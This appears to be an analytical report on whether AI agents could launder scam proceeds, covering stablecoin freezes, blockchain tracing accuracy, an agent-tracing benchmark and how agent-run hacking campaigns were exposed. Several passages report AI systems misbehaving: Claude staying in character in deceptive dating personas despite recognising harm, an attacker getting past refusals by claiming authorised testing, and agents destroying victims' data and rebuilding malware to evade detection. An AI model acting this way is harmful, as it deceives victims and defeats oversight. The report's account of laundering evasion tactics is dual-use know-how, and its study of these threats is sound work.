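By July 2025, Tether had blacklisted 5,188 addresses on two major blockchains and frozen more than $2.9 billion, according to BlockSec. *StableAML* (2026) cites later totals of more than $4 billion in USDT and more than $1 billion in USDC. Combined, the two later totals equal about 6% of what Chainalysis estimates criminals laundered in 2025 alone.

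BlockSec also examined 151 addresses that Tether blacklisted in the second half of June 2025. They had received $807.8 million in total and still held $86.3 million when Tether froze them, so the freeze caught about 11% of the money. Around 54% of the addresses had already sent out at least 90% of what they had received, and 10% were empty. But 17% had never sent anything, so the freeze caught everything they had received.

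The 11% probably understates how well the freezes worked. Many of the addresses had received money from other blacklisted addresses, so BlockSec may have counted some of the same dollars several times. In one respect the figure overstates the freezes' effect, because it leaves out criminal wallets that Tether never froze. The freezes also happened during a conflict between Israel and Iran, and scammers may use their wallets differently.

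The ten largest addresses held 62% of the frozen money, while the median address held about $40,000. If agents spread stolen money over thousands of wallets with a few hundred dollars in each, investigators would need to identify many more addresses to freeze the same amount.

Issuers can act much faster when a theft is large and obvious. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) describes freezes worth almost half as much as all the earlier ones in *StableAML*'s totals combined. The exchange presumably knew what it had lost and could tell the issuers where to look, but scam victims rarely have that kind of information or influence.

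A freeze also works only while the money is in a token that somebody can freeze. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) followed 1,832 payments of more than $1,000 from victims of a scam that tricks people into paying a lookalike address. About 78% of the payments arrived as stablecoins, but most of the money it could trace to an exit left as ether, the Ethereum blockchain's own currency. Ether has no issuer, so nobody can blacklist an address that holds it.

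Money from romance and impersonation scams can move in the opposite direction, into stablecoins. Mungekar paid in ether, which the scammers converted to USDT. FATF explains that unlicensed brokers typically demand stablecoins, so money that was held in another currency may become freezable again just before cash-out. Agents could change currencies more often, but they would still have to give the broker a currency it accepts.

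### Freezing too much or too little

Issuers face criticism from both sides. Daodu reports that some of the wallets frozen after the Binance hack did not belong to hackers. Innocent users can lose access to their stablecoins if their wallets have received tainted money. EMM Legal advises anyone affected to find out first who asked for the freeze, because that determines whom to contact and what evidence to provide. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) points out that the power to freeze funds allows a quick response but gives issuers a great deal of discretion.

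There appear to be no published figures on how many freezes affect innocent people, which makes proposals for faster or fully automatic freezes hard to judge. Such freezes would help against agents that move money in seconds, but each mistake would lock somebody out of their savings, perhaps for weeks.

The Huione wallet is a strong example of the opposite mistake, failing to freeze a suspicious wallet. Analysts who worked with ICIJ found that it sent out at least $1.4 billion in USDT between late August and mid-October 2025, or about $30 million a day. Most of the money from Mungekar's scam went to the wallet. Chainalysis and TRM Labs, both partners of Tether, had labelled it as Huione's. Tether had still not frozen it when ICIJ published its article, and by then little money was moving through it.

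A blockchain-tracing executive told ICIJ that Tether had no legal obligation to act. The wallet's owner did not need speed or clever software, because Tether could have stopped the transfers but did not.

### What FATF and US law expect of issuers

In its March 2026 report, FATF mainly tries to get issuers to use their powers more consistently. It cites a Chainalysis estimate that stablecoins made up 84% of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions in 2025. FATF says most illicit stablecoin activity happens after the tokens leave the issuer's direct customers, whose identities the issuer checks. Few jurisdictions have rules that account for how stablecoins differ from other crypto.

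A non-binding FATF report recommends that countries consider requiring issuers to be able to freeze tokens anywhere, and to destroy and reissue them. Reissuing matters to victims because a freeze only stops the money from moving. The report also encourages issuers to monitor how people use their tokens and to give police a contact who is available at all hours, though the contact would help only after someone had traced the money.

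One of FATF's suggestions, an allow-list, would affect agents much more directly because only approved wallets could hold or receive the token. A Swiss financial institution plans to issue such a stablecoin, with banks or crypto firms verifying the owner of every wallet, including self-hosted ones. An agent could still create any number of wallets, but none could receive the token until a firm had verified a person or company as the wallet's owner. A rented or invented identity could pass this check, as it can at a bank. FATF also warns that allow-lists may drive away people who want privacy, which is probably why blacklists are more common.

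Stricter controls may also push criminals towards other tokens. FATF (2026) reports that Huione launched its own freeze-resistant stablecoin after an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group. Such a token is useful only if brokers and suppliers accept it, which limits the threat for now.

The GENIUS Act of 2025, the main US law on stablecoins, affirms that issuers operating in the country must follow federal rules designed to stop criminals from moving money, according to ICIJ. Tether, which issues USDT, is based in El Salvador, so the law's effect on USDT depends partly on how far US authorities can enforce it against a foreign issuer. The United States has done less about self-hosted wallets because FinCEN dropped its proposal on them in October 2026.

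### When exchanges let the money through

Exchanges have received large sums even from a notorious sender, whose transfers should be the easiest to screen. ICIJ found that Huione wallets sent hundreds of millions of dollars in USDT to customer accounts at Binance between July 2024 and July 2025. Huione wallets also sent money to accounts at OKX between February and July 2025. US authorities were scrutinizing both exchanges more closely at the time, and the transfers continued after the Treasury publicly named Huione. ICIJ does not say how many of these deposits the exchanges held or reported, so some of their controls may have worked, but the size of the flow suggests that many did not.

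Exchanges can also miss that one group controls many accounts. In June 2025, Spain's Guardia Civil broke up an investment fraud that had allegedly laundered €460 million from more than 5,000 victims. FATF (2026) reports that the network moved the money through payment companies and through exchange accounts in different names. Each exchange could have checked every name without discovering that the same group controlled the accounts. AI agents could run more such accounts at once, though each account would still need a name that passed the checks.

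Criminals can also choose an exchange that checks very little. Among jurisdictions that do not ban crypto businesses outright, 58% told FATF they had licensed or registered one. Some offshore exchanges advise customers to disguise their location or give false information. Others pose as ordinary customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then pass their own users' transactions through those accounts, so the licensed exchange sees one busy customer and has no record of the people behind it.

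In these cases the launderers succeeded because exchanges accepted money from known criminals, failed to connect related accounts or barely checked their customers. Fixing those weaknesses would help against AI agents as much as against people, and exchanges could start without being able to tell the two apart.

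## Could chain analytics trace money moved by agents?

Chain analytics could usually trace money moved by agents, because a public blockchain records every transfer no matter who or what makes it. Identifying who owns the money is harder and usually depends on outside information, such as an exchange's customer records. Agents could make tracing more expensive by making far more transfers, and could avoid some of the habits that help investigators link a person's wallets. Investigators have AI agents too. In the best public test, an agent traced small cases fairly well but found less than 2% of the relevant transfers in each of the three largest cases.

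### Following the money and naming its owner

Investigators trace money by following it from address to address and trying to find out who controls those addresses, a step called attribution. In the teacher's case, they might start with her report to the bank, which leads to the shop worker's account and then to the exchange that sold him stablecoins. The exchange can tell them which address he sent the coins to. The blockchain shows every later transfer but doesn't record names.

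Investigators can often use a technique called clustering to work out that several Bitcoin addresses have the same owner. A Bitcoin wallet may hold separate sums at many addresses, and it combines several when no single sum is large enough for a payment. Spending from each address requires that address's secret key, so addresses that fund the same payment probably have the same owner.

| Payment | Spends from | What it suggests |
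|---|---|---|
| 1 | Addresses A and B | One person has the keys to A and B |
| 2 | Addresses B and C | The same person also has the key to C |
| 3 | Address C, to an exchange | The exchange may know that person's name |

A and C never appear in the same payment, but B connects them. If the exchange names the customer who received the third payment, investigators have a suspect for every transaction involving A, B or C.

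The multi-input rule, also called co-spending, can go wrong when several people deliberately combine their payments in one transaction. The software would then treat all their addresses as belonging to one owner, along with every other address it had already linked to each of them. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that such errors can lead to missed or even false convictions.

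Other rules are based on change, the money returned to the sender. Someone who spends one bitcoin to make a payment of 0.3 gets most of the rest back, often at a new address, and software can guess which address that is. These guesses are harder to check. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) points out that researchers lacked reliable data on which addresses received change, and that many studies left these rules out.

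### Why stablecoins need different methods

The teacher's stablecoins would probably move on Tron or Ethereum instead. The *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) describes Tron as a primary network for stablecoin transfers and Ethereum as a base for more complex operations.

The multi-input rule does not work on either network, because each keeps a running balance for every address, as a bank does for every account. Someone with money at addresses A and B has to make a separate transfer from each. A transfer from A to B shows only that A paid B, and the two addresses could belong to strangers. One Ethereum transaction can include transfers from several addresses, but this often happens because people are exchanging one token for another, so it does not suggest a common owner.

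Investigators look for other connections between wallets. An exchange usually gives each customer a personal deposit address, so two self-hosted wallets that pay into the same address may belong to the same customer. A new wallet usually needs some of the network's own currency to pay transaction fees, and whoever supplied that currency may be connected to the wallet's owner. Wallets that repeatedly forward similar sums at similar times may also be linked.

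These clues are generally weaker than a shared Bitcoin payment. The deposit address could belong to a broker with hundreds of clients, and a company may pay fees for thousands of unrelated users. Investigators therefore rely heavily on databases of labelled addresses, like those exchanges use to screen deposits.

### What an agent would change

Some methods depend more on human behaviour than others. The last column of this table is inferred from how the methods work, not from tests on criminals' agents.

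| Basis of the method | Example | Likely effect of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| How the ledger works | Each transfer shows the sender, recipient, amount and time | None |
| How wallet software behaves | A Bitcoin wallet combines several addresses to make a payment | Small if the agent uses ordinary wallet software |
| Human habits | Someone reuses an address or is active only at certain hours | Large |
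| Outside information | An exchange names a customer, or a victim reports an address | Small, though there may be fewer accomplices to question |

Some methods fit more than one row. Harrigan and Fretter's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) found that the multi-input rule works so well on Bitcoin mainly because people reuse addresses and combine them when they don't need to. An agent could avoid both habits, so even a rule based on secret keys would become somewhat less effective.

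Active hours are a clue that depends even more on a human running the wallet. If a wallet goes quiet for the same eight hours every day, its owner may be asleep, which hints at a time zone. An agent doesn't sleep, so its active hours would be weak evidence of where the operator lives.

Some new tools still assume that launderers keep human hours. *RiskTagger* (Lin, Chen et al., 2025) describes an AI agent that labels suspicious crypto accounts. Its instructions list large transfers outside business hours, such as between 2 and 4 am, as a warning sign. That makes more sense for a local business than for a blockchain that people use from every time zone. In one published example, the model classed two large transfers as within business hours but still flagged their timing as suspicious because the money had arrived late the night before.

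Agents may also move money in distinctive ways. As with bank accounts, wallets run by the same software might show similar patterns of activity, but investigators would have to distinguish these wallets from those of the many legitimate programs that trade crypto around the clock.

### How accurate is attribution?

The accuracy of clustering is hard to measure because only the owner knows for certain which addresses belong together. One early test used a security flaw in a Bitcoin wallet program that exposed the contents of 37,585 wallets. The multi-input rule alone identified more than 69% of the addresses in these wallets. But the test was in 2015, and the wallets belonged to ordinary users who probably weren't trying to hide from investigators.

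*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) reports a test closer to police work. The test compared the addresses that Chainalysis had attributed to three criminal services, a mixer and two darknet markets, with the services' real addresses, taken from records police had seized. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) gives the results for each service.

| Service | Its addresses that Chainalysis had identified | False positives |
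|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | 95% | 0.11% |

Chainalysis was rarely wrong when it named a service, but it missed between a twentieth and three-quarters of the addresses. Marrinan explains that tracing companies aim for at least 99% accuracy because police and prosecutors have to prove their cases. This makes sense for a trial, where a false accusation is worse than a missed address. It suits an exchange less well, because a deposit from a missed address may look clean.

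The false-positive rates are reassuring, but they may not show how errors are distributed. An error rate of 0.15% in a cluster of 10,000 addresses would mean only 15 wrong addresses. But one mistaken link can merge two whole clusters, so a few cases could have serious errors while most have none.

The study also covers only three services, all of which closed before 2020. Lubbertsen and colleagues found that coverage changed over time and depended heavily on identifying certain key addresses. When they added data from a second tracing company, they had difficulty drawing general conclusions. Their results are good evidence about Chainalysis's work on older darknet services, but weak evidence about how well anyone can attribute stablecoin wallets run by agents.

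### The Sterlingov case

In *United States v. Sterlingov*, the defence argued that a court should not rely on tracing software with no known error rate. Roman Sterlingov helped run the mixer Bitcoin Fog from 2011 to 2021, according to the IRS's *Bitcoin Fog operator sentenced for money laundering conspiracy* (2024). L33tz and Baydakova report that prosecutors said the mixer had processed close to $336 million in bitcoin. Two government expert witnesses had relied on Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software, to identify the mixer's addresses.

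Before the trial, the defence asked Judge Randolph Moss to exclude this evidence under the Daubert test, which US federal courts use to assess expert testimony. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) lists what a judge may consider, including whether other experts have reviewed the method, whether it has a known or potential error rate, and whether the field accepts it.

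Sterlingov's lawyers called Reactor "junk science". Their expert, Jonelle Still, worked for CipherTrace, another crypto intelligence company. According to Fortune (2024), she called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and the investigation "massively incomplete", and noted that no standards body oversees such companies.

Moss allowed the evidence. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), he agreed that some of the methods had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis did not keep a central record of its error rate, but he found substantial evidence that the software was highly reliable and, if anything, conservative. Conventus Law's *The Bitcoin Fog Case* says that legal requests, leaked data and other tracing tools had corroborated Reactor's results, and that nobody had identified a false positive in extensive real-world use. The defence could still challenge the software before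 the jury.

Moss also said that anyone could check a particular cluster against the public blockchain with "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work". This is a strong argument for the multi-input rule, which is simple and uses only public data, but it is less convincing for Reactor's behavioural rules, which depend on patterns Chainalysis has found in particular services. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the defence received a more detailed description of these rules at the court's urging. But TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows*, which criticises the decision, says the court refused access to the source code.

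The lack of known false positives is also weaker evidence than a measured error rate, because an investigator who never learns who really owns an address can't discover that the software was wrong. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* quotes official guidance from 2023 that judges should receive an estimate of the error rate where possible. The *Ghost Clusters* study offered something close to such an estimate, but it came out about 18 months after the ruling and did not cover Bitcoin Fog.

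The jury convicted Sterlingov, and in November 2024 Moss sentenced him to 12 and a half years in prison. On appeal, the defence argued that the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer was circumstantial (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). *Roman Sterlingov*, a campaign page that calls for his pardon, says the analytics firm ChainArgos told the appeals court that the prosecution had relied on addresses outside Chainalysis's own Bitcoin Fog clusters. Chainalysis filed a brief supporting the government.

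In September 2026 the appeals court upheld the conviction. It found that prosecutors had introduced forensic evidence reliable enough to link Sterlingov to the mixer, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The decision should help prosecutors who rely on blockchain tracing, but it concerned a Bitcoin service run by a person. A defendant accused of using agents to move stablecoins could still argue that the methods used on Ethereum or Tron are less reliable.

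### More transfers and more blockchains

Agents can use extra transfers to make a trail much longer and slower to follow, but they cannot break it this way or extend it endlessly. Suppose they split the teacher's $20,000 among three wallets, then split each share among three more, and so on. After five rounds, 243 wallets would hold about $82 each. After ten, 59,049 wallets would hold about 34 cents each, and transaction fees would probably have used up much of the money.

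The operator also has to gather the money again to spend much of it in one place. Investigators can therefore work backwards from a broker's wallet or an exchange deposit, without following every branch from the start.

To follow money between blockchains, investigators have to match separate transactions. A service called a bridge typically accepts a deposit on one blockchain and makes a payment on another. RiskTagger matches the two by comparing amounts, times and the technical records that bridges leave, but it can handle only bridges and blockchains that publish suitable data. It followed one trail of money from the 2025 hack of the exchange Bybit through several wallets to THORChain, a service that converted the money from ether into bitcoin and another currency.

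*A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) reports that services which swap tokens without taking custody of them have multiplied. Unlike an exchange, such a service may have no customer records for investigators to request.

The speed of transfers matters less for tracing than their number. A payment that leaves a bridge seconds after a deposit of the same size is often easier to match to that deposit than one that leaves a week later, when thousands of other payments could also fit. Fast transfers are mainly a problem for anyone trying to freeze the money before it moves again.

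Each uncertain match weakens the evidence, though. If each match had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a trail with ten bridge crossings would have about a 60% chance of being entirely right. That might be enough for an exchange to hold a deposit while it asks questions, but not for a criminal conviction without other evidence.

The trail also becomes ambiguous when money from different sources mixes. Suppose the teacher's $20,000 enters a wallet that already holds $80,000 from elsewhere, and the wallet then sends out $20,000. The ledger cannot show whose money left. An investigator could count 20% of the payment as hers, or assume that the oldest money leaves first and count none of it. Agents could create this ambiguity in many more wallets. Better software would not remove it, because the answer depends on which accounting rule a court or exchange accepts.

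### A record that lasts

Investigators can trace crypto transfers years later because nobody can delete them. When they identify a wallet's owner, they also learn something about all its earlier transfers. For example, Chainalysis first estimated that criminals received $24.2 billion in crypto in 2023, but raised the figure to $46.1 billion a year later (*The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, 2025). It did so largely because it had identified more criminal organisations, including vendors that operated through Huione.

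An agent that adapts to current tracing methods can change how it moves money next, but its old transfers stay exposed to methods that investigators develop later. An operator who is caught for one scam may also reveal the wallets used in many others.

But a late discovery is of limited use to victims, since the money may be long gone, so the permanent record is more useful for prosecuting an operator than for returning the teacher's savings. The other evidence doesn't last as well as that record. An exchange may have deleted its login records or gone out of business, and the shop worker may no longer remember who rented his account.

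### Investigators' agents

Much of this work is still done by hand. The U.S. Department of Justice credited Sterlingov's conviction to a team that had been "painstakingly tracing bitcoin through the blockchain". AI agents could make tracing much cheaper, and might let police trace thefts as small as the teacher's.

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the most detailed public test. It covers 24 real cases from 2018 to 2025, with about 5.05 million Ethereum transfers. In each case, an agent started with a few known transfers and could look up an address's payments, inspect a transaction or check whether someone had swapped one token for another. It decided which trails to follow and when to stop, then submitted a list of the transfers it considered part of the case. The researchers compared this list with labels from two earlier studies.

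An agent based on GPT-6 Astra attempted each case once. On average, 81% of the transfers it submitted were correct, and it submitted 60% of the transfers it should have found. The paper's summary also gives a figure of 85%, but this is the share of relevant transfers that appeared in the agent's search results, including many it left out of its answer.

The averages hide large differences between cases.

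| Case | Relevant transfers | Transfers submitted | Share of submissions that were correct | Share of relevant transfers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 45 | 98% | 98% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 8% | 94% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 17% | 0.5% |
| PlusToken | 48,074 | 903 | 100% | 1.9% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85% | 0.4% |

In the Bitpoint case, the agent found almost all the relevant transfers but mixed them in with hundreds of others. In the BadgerDAO case, all 189 relevant transfers appeared in its search results, but it submitted only one, which the researchers had given it at the start.

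The agent also missed almost all the relevant transfers in the three largest cases, Upbit, Bybit and PlusToken. These cases contain 98% of the relevant transfers, but the 60% average gives them little weight because it counts each case equally. Across all 24 cases, the agent found about 12,000 of roughly 692,000 relevant transfers, or less than 2%. In the other 21 cases combined, it found about 62%.

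Part of this failure comes from the test, which limited the agent to 50 rounds of searching. A longer run, or several agents working on different branches, might do much better. Some omissions were also sensible. In one case, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers that it had seen, but 192 of them had moved no money.

Large cases continue, however. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes October's theft from Binance as the largest in crypto's history. The theft was more than four times the size of the Bybit hack. Agents could also turn a modest scam into a large tracing case by making many more transfers.

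One model reported a much larger share of the relevant transfers it saw than the others did. Fu and colleagues ran four OpenAI models three times each on the Bybit case, and at least 87% of the transfers each model submitted were correct. All four saw only about 1% or 2% of the relevant transfers. But GPT-6 Astra included about half of those in its answer, while the other three each included less than 5%. An agent can evidently find the right evidence and then fail to report it, so a police force would need to keep the full search record as well as the answer.

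The benchmark probably makes tracing look easier than it would be against an active launderer, because the records were complete before the tracing agent started. Fu and colleagues suggest replaying old cases in time order to test whether an agent can keep up as money moves. The cases are also mostly hacks, and all the transfers were on Ethereum. PlusToken, a Ponzi scheme, is one of the cases closest to an investment scam, and the agent found less than 2% of its relevant transfers.

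AMLBench also tests only whether an agent can follow money, not whether it can name the owner. The agent reconstructed the money trail from the Uranium Finance theft almost perfectly. But when a man went on trial over the theft in September 2026, his lawyer argued that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. In a scam run end to end by AI, no person would make the individual transfers, so prosecutors would have to connect a person to the agent itself, or to the money at cash-out.

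A test of RiskTagger on the Bybit hack gives a rough idea of how well an agent can judge individual accounts. Lin and colleagues compared its risk ratings with human ones for 113 accounts, and the two agreed on 95, or 84%. But both rated 78 of those 95 as low risk or no risk. Of the 17 accounts that the humans rated as high risk, RiskTagger rated only ten as high risk. The human raters were two of the paper's authors, so the comparison was not independent.

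Two of RiskTagger's errors would matter in practice. It rated one of Bybit's own addresses as high risk because large sums had passed between it and suspicious accounts. If an exchange acted on such a rating automatically, it could delay many innocent customers' deposits. RiskTagger also found no risk in five accounts that had made very small transfers to or from known Bybit hack accounts. That would be a serious weakness against agents that split money into many small transfers.

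Companies are already selling similar tools. In March 2026 Chainalysis announced AI agents for investigators and compliance staff, with rollout due to begin that summer. CoinGeek reports that the agents draw on data from more than ten million investigations. Early uses included adding background to alerts, writing summary reports and searching public sources. Chainalysis says that the same data and rules will always produce the same result, with "no room for hallucinated outputs". It also says that people will decide how much the agents do alone.

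Access to a large database of labelled addresses could give these agents an advantage over the ones in the academic tests. It would not fill gaps in the database, though, and an agent that always gives the same answer can still be wrong. CoinGeek's account cites no independent test. Police could run one by giving the agents a few starting transfers from a service whose records they had seized but not yet released, then comparing the addresses the agents find with those in the records.

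## Which human mistakes expose scammers now, and do agents make them too?

Financial criminals often give themselves away through the people they employ, through carelessness or through spending the money. AI agents would remove much of the exposure from staff but very little from spending. So far, operations that use agents still make careless mistakes. In 2026, researchers uncovered several large agent-run hacking campaigns because somebody had left a server open to the internet. Researchers could usually tell from these servers what the agents had done, but not who had started them.

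### How investigators identified financial criminals

| Case | What gave them away | Source of the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Zhimin Qian, investment fraud | Her assistant could not explain the money for London houses | Spending |
| Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan, Bitfinex hack | A file of wallet keys in a cloud storage account | Carelessness |
| Indian workers in scam centres | An exchange noticed them sending wages home | Staff |
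| A hacker in Addis Ababa | He asked a stolen AI agent to edit his résumé | Carelessness |
| Prince Group, scam compounds | Not clear from the charges | Unknown |

Qian defrauded more than 100,000 people between 2014 and 2017, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. She moved to London with the proceeds in bitcoin. British police took an interest in 2018, after her assistant tried to buy expensive houses and couldn't convincingly explain where the money came from. Police seized 61,000 bitcoin, worth more than $5 billion, and Qian was sentenced to over 11 years in prison. Asking a house buyer where the money came from would work just as well if agents had found and persuaded every victim.

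In 2016, a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the Bitfinex exchange. According to US court papers from 2022, investigators traced some of it to accounts belonging to Lichtenstein and Morgan, a married couple in New York. Some of the bitcoin was also spent on a Walmart gift card, which somebody used through the store's app in Morgan's name. With a warrant, investigators searched Lichtenstein's cloud storage and decrypted a file that listed about 2,000 wallet addresses and their keys, which let them recover most of the stolen bitcoin.

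The hacker in Addis Ababa revealed his identity while using AI agents. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that he copied the agents onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, downloaded his files and gave them to researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions. In one, he asked Claude to edit a résumé with his full name, education and LinkedIn profile. In another, he confirmed his home internet address.

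The Prince Group case is harder to classify. US prosecutors charged the group's chairman, Chen Zhi, with overseeing forced-labour scam compounds in Cambodia. The charges describe records he allegedly kept of the compounds and their profits, but not how investigators first obtained them.

Solved cases overrepresent careless criminals, who are easier to catch. If 100 of every 1,000 scammers were careless, and police caught 20% of them and 1% of the others, they would catch 20 careless scammers and nine careful ones. About 70% of the scammers caught would be careless, compared with 10% of all scammers. Famous cases also involve sums large enough to justify years of police work, unlike the teacher's $20,000.

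### Fewer staff, but the same need to spend

In a scam compound with hundreds of workers, information can leak when workers escape, argue about pay, phone home or talk to the police after a raid. The Poipet network's chats, which OpenAI could read, even covered visa overstays and recruitment bonuses. A scam run entirely by AI would have no payroll and no dormitory for police to raid.

Mules, cash brokers and anyone paid to appear on video calls could still talk to the police, but they would probably know less than a compound worker, who can describe the building, the managers and the other staff.

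Spending exposes the operator of an automated scam much as it exposed scammers before. To buy a house or a car, the operator still has to explain to a seller, a lawyer or a bank where the money came from. An operator with no staff to pay may have fewer expenses, but also keeps more of the proceeds.

Using agents adds one new expense, the bill for the models. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a hacking campaign investigated by the security company Gambit. The operator spent $7,005.71 in four weeks through an account with OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Police could ask such a service who paid and how, but the answer can point to the wrong person. Anthropic found criminals running attacks with access keys stolen from its customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers.

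### Google's automated attack

In November 2026, Google described what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran with no human involvement at any stage. The system compared widely used software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and ran code to exploit it (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

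The tools were fast but not stealthy, and they left obvious forensic traces. Investigators also had data from the attackers' staging server, a machine that holds tools and stolen files during an attack. The data suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, and a configuration file included instructions on where to enter access keys. A person had therefore set up the system, even if nobody supervised the intrusion. Google did not name a group or a state.

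An intrusion is only partial evidence about scams. An attacker can fail repeatedly against software with little consequence, but a person who receives a string of clumsy messages stops replying, so an agent that scams people has more reason to be careful. Scam victims also have no intrusion logs to hand over. The Google case provides no evidence about collecting or laundering a payment.

The people who run scam agents might make more familiar mistakes, such as leaving a server exposed. An agent that talks to thousands of people has to store notes, just as the agent in the WhatsApp experiment relied on daily summaries of its chats. An exposed server could contain a list of victims, what each had agreed to pay and the accounts meant to receive the money. A bank that got the list in time could warn customers who had not yet paid.

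### One operator, many attacks

Several other cases from 2026 show how operations run with agents come to light.

| Targets | Scale | How researchers learned of it | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government | 150 gigabytes of data | The attacker's chats with Claude were accessible online | One operator |
| Retailers and other companies | At least 27 companies, over 600,000 cards | Gambit recovered the staging server | No named group or country |
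| Online shops | More than 100 companies | The control panels had no login | A Chinese-speaking hacker |
| Payment processors | Three processors, 737,793 cards | The operator's server was open | No known group |

The Mexican breach began in December 2025 and lasted about a month, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* reports that AI-assisted work produced around 75% of the commands run on the victims' systems. Gambit discovered the attack through the exposed chats.

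In the 27-company campaign, the operator typed 1,951 prompts in 260 sessions, or only a few for each target. The agents' cleanup routines destroyed some victims' data, including a bicycle retailer's. A careful thief would probably have avoided that, because missing data makes an investigation more likely.

Gambit's report on the campaign led Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge to search for other exposed servers running the same kinds of software (*Inside Cairn*, Snorre, 2026). Cairn is a free program that coordinates AI agents, and its users watch the agents through a web page. Fagerland found more than 20 such pages that were probably in criminal use and had no effective access control. One displayed the login for the server where the attacker stored stolen data.

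Fourteen of the pages, with more than 1,100 attack projects among them, appeared to belong to one group. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) says that the group's agents broke into more than 100 companies on instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland estimated the cost at about $5,000, or $50 per break-in. He told Reuters that this was evidence of agents carrying out complex intrusions without human intervention, four weeks before Google announced its "first".

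At these prices, an exposed server may be a small loss to the operator, since someone with a few thousand dollars can rent another and start again. Fagerland saw new control pages appear soon after he found the first ones. When police raid a compound, by contrast, it loses its building, equipment and workers.

SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes another open server, found in November. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that the server held agent logs, scripts and the stolen card data. SOCRadar had not seen the cards offered for sale, so the case is evidence that agents stole the cards, but not that anyone cashed them out.

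These cases may not come from four separate operators, because three involved Cairn and two involved Chinese instructions and attacks on online shops. The sample is also biased, since an operator who secured the server would not appear in the table. Fagerland also found some protected Cairn pages but could not tell what was happening behind them.

Among the agent-run attacks described here, only the one from Addis Ababa led researchers to a probable individual, who they believe is a young man living there. The agents' logs recorded his attacks, but he revealed the identifying details himself by discussing personal matters with an agent. An operator who never did so could leave equally full records of the crime but no name. Investigators would then have to trace the money, the server rental or the AI bill to find the person.

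### Agents make careless mistakes too

An AI coding tool exposed the data of Jerry's Store, a criminal service that checked whether stolen payment cards still worked. The operators used the tool, Cursor, to help run the service. Hackread's *Misconfigured Server Run by Hackers Leaks 345,000 Stolen Credit Cards* says Cursor generated and ran an insecure command. Firstpost's *Dark web scammers leak 345000 credit card records through vibe coding* reports that the operators had given vague instructions and failed to check the result, a web page anyone could open without a password.

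A single mistake also reveals more when software runs the scam. A worker who uses the wrong phone may expose one mule account, but if one server runs every conversation, a careless setting on it could expose the whole scam at once, including the operator's instructions and the agent's reasoning.

Agents also make things up. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attackers who had to check the results Claude claimed because some were false. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Google's case a year later suggests that the obstacle had shrunk considerably, at least where a computer can test whether an attack worked. A scam agent might still contradict itself to a victim about its invented life, and no software test would reliably catch that.

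Agents could also help operators correct their mistakes. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it. A scammer's agent could similarly check its own servers for open pages. The exposed servers of 2026 give investigators good reason to look for more, but operators may not keep making the same mistake.

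### What AI companies can see

If the teacher's confidant had been an agent running on Claude or ChatGPT, the AI company would have had the agent's messages weeks before her bank saw any money move.

A scam can be hard to recognise even with access to its conversations. Anthropic found that the instructions behind the dating-app personas read like those of an ordinary companion app, and that no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money. An investigator had to look across many accounts to understand the operation. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

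The Addis Ababa sessions show that a model's refusals may reveal little. Across more than 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and OpenAI's Codex flagged one. The attacker usually said he was doing authorised security testing, as thousands of honest professionals do. Most of the flags came when he asked how to make money from stolen data, which does not fit that explanation. Requests about moving a victim's money might stand out similarly, though the attacker eventually got a list of suggestions for profiting from the data.

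An operator can also divide the work so that no company sees all of it. The dating-app studio used separate AI providers for conversation, suggested replies and profile pictures, and reached Claude through resellers that rotated accounts. Anthropic closed the accounts it could link to the studio and shared its findings with the other AI companies. It also gave Apple and Google information about the apps' publishers.

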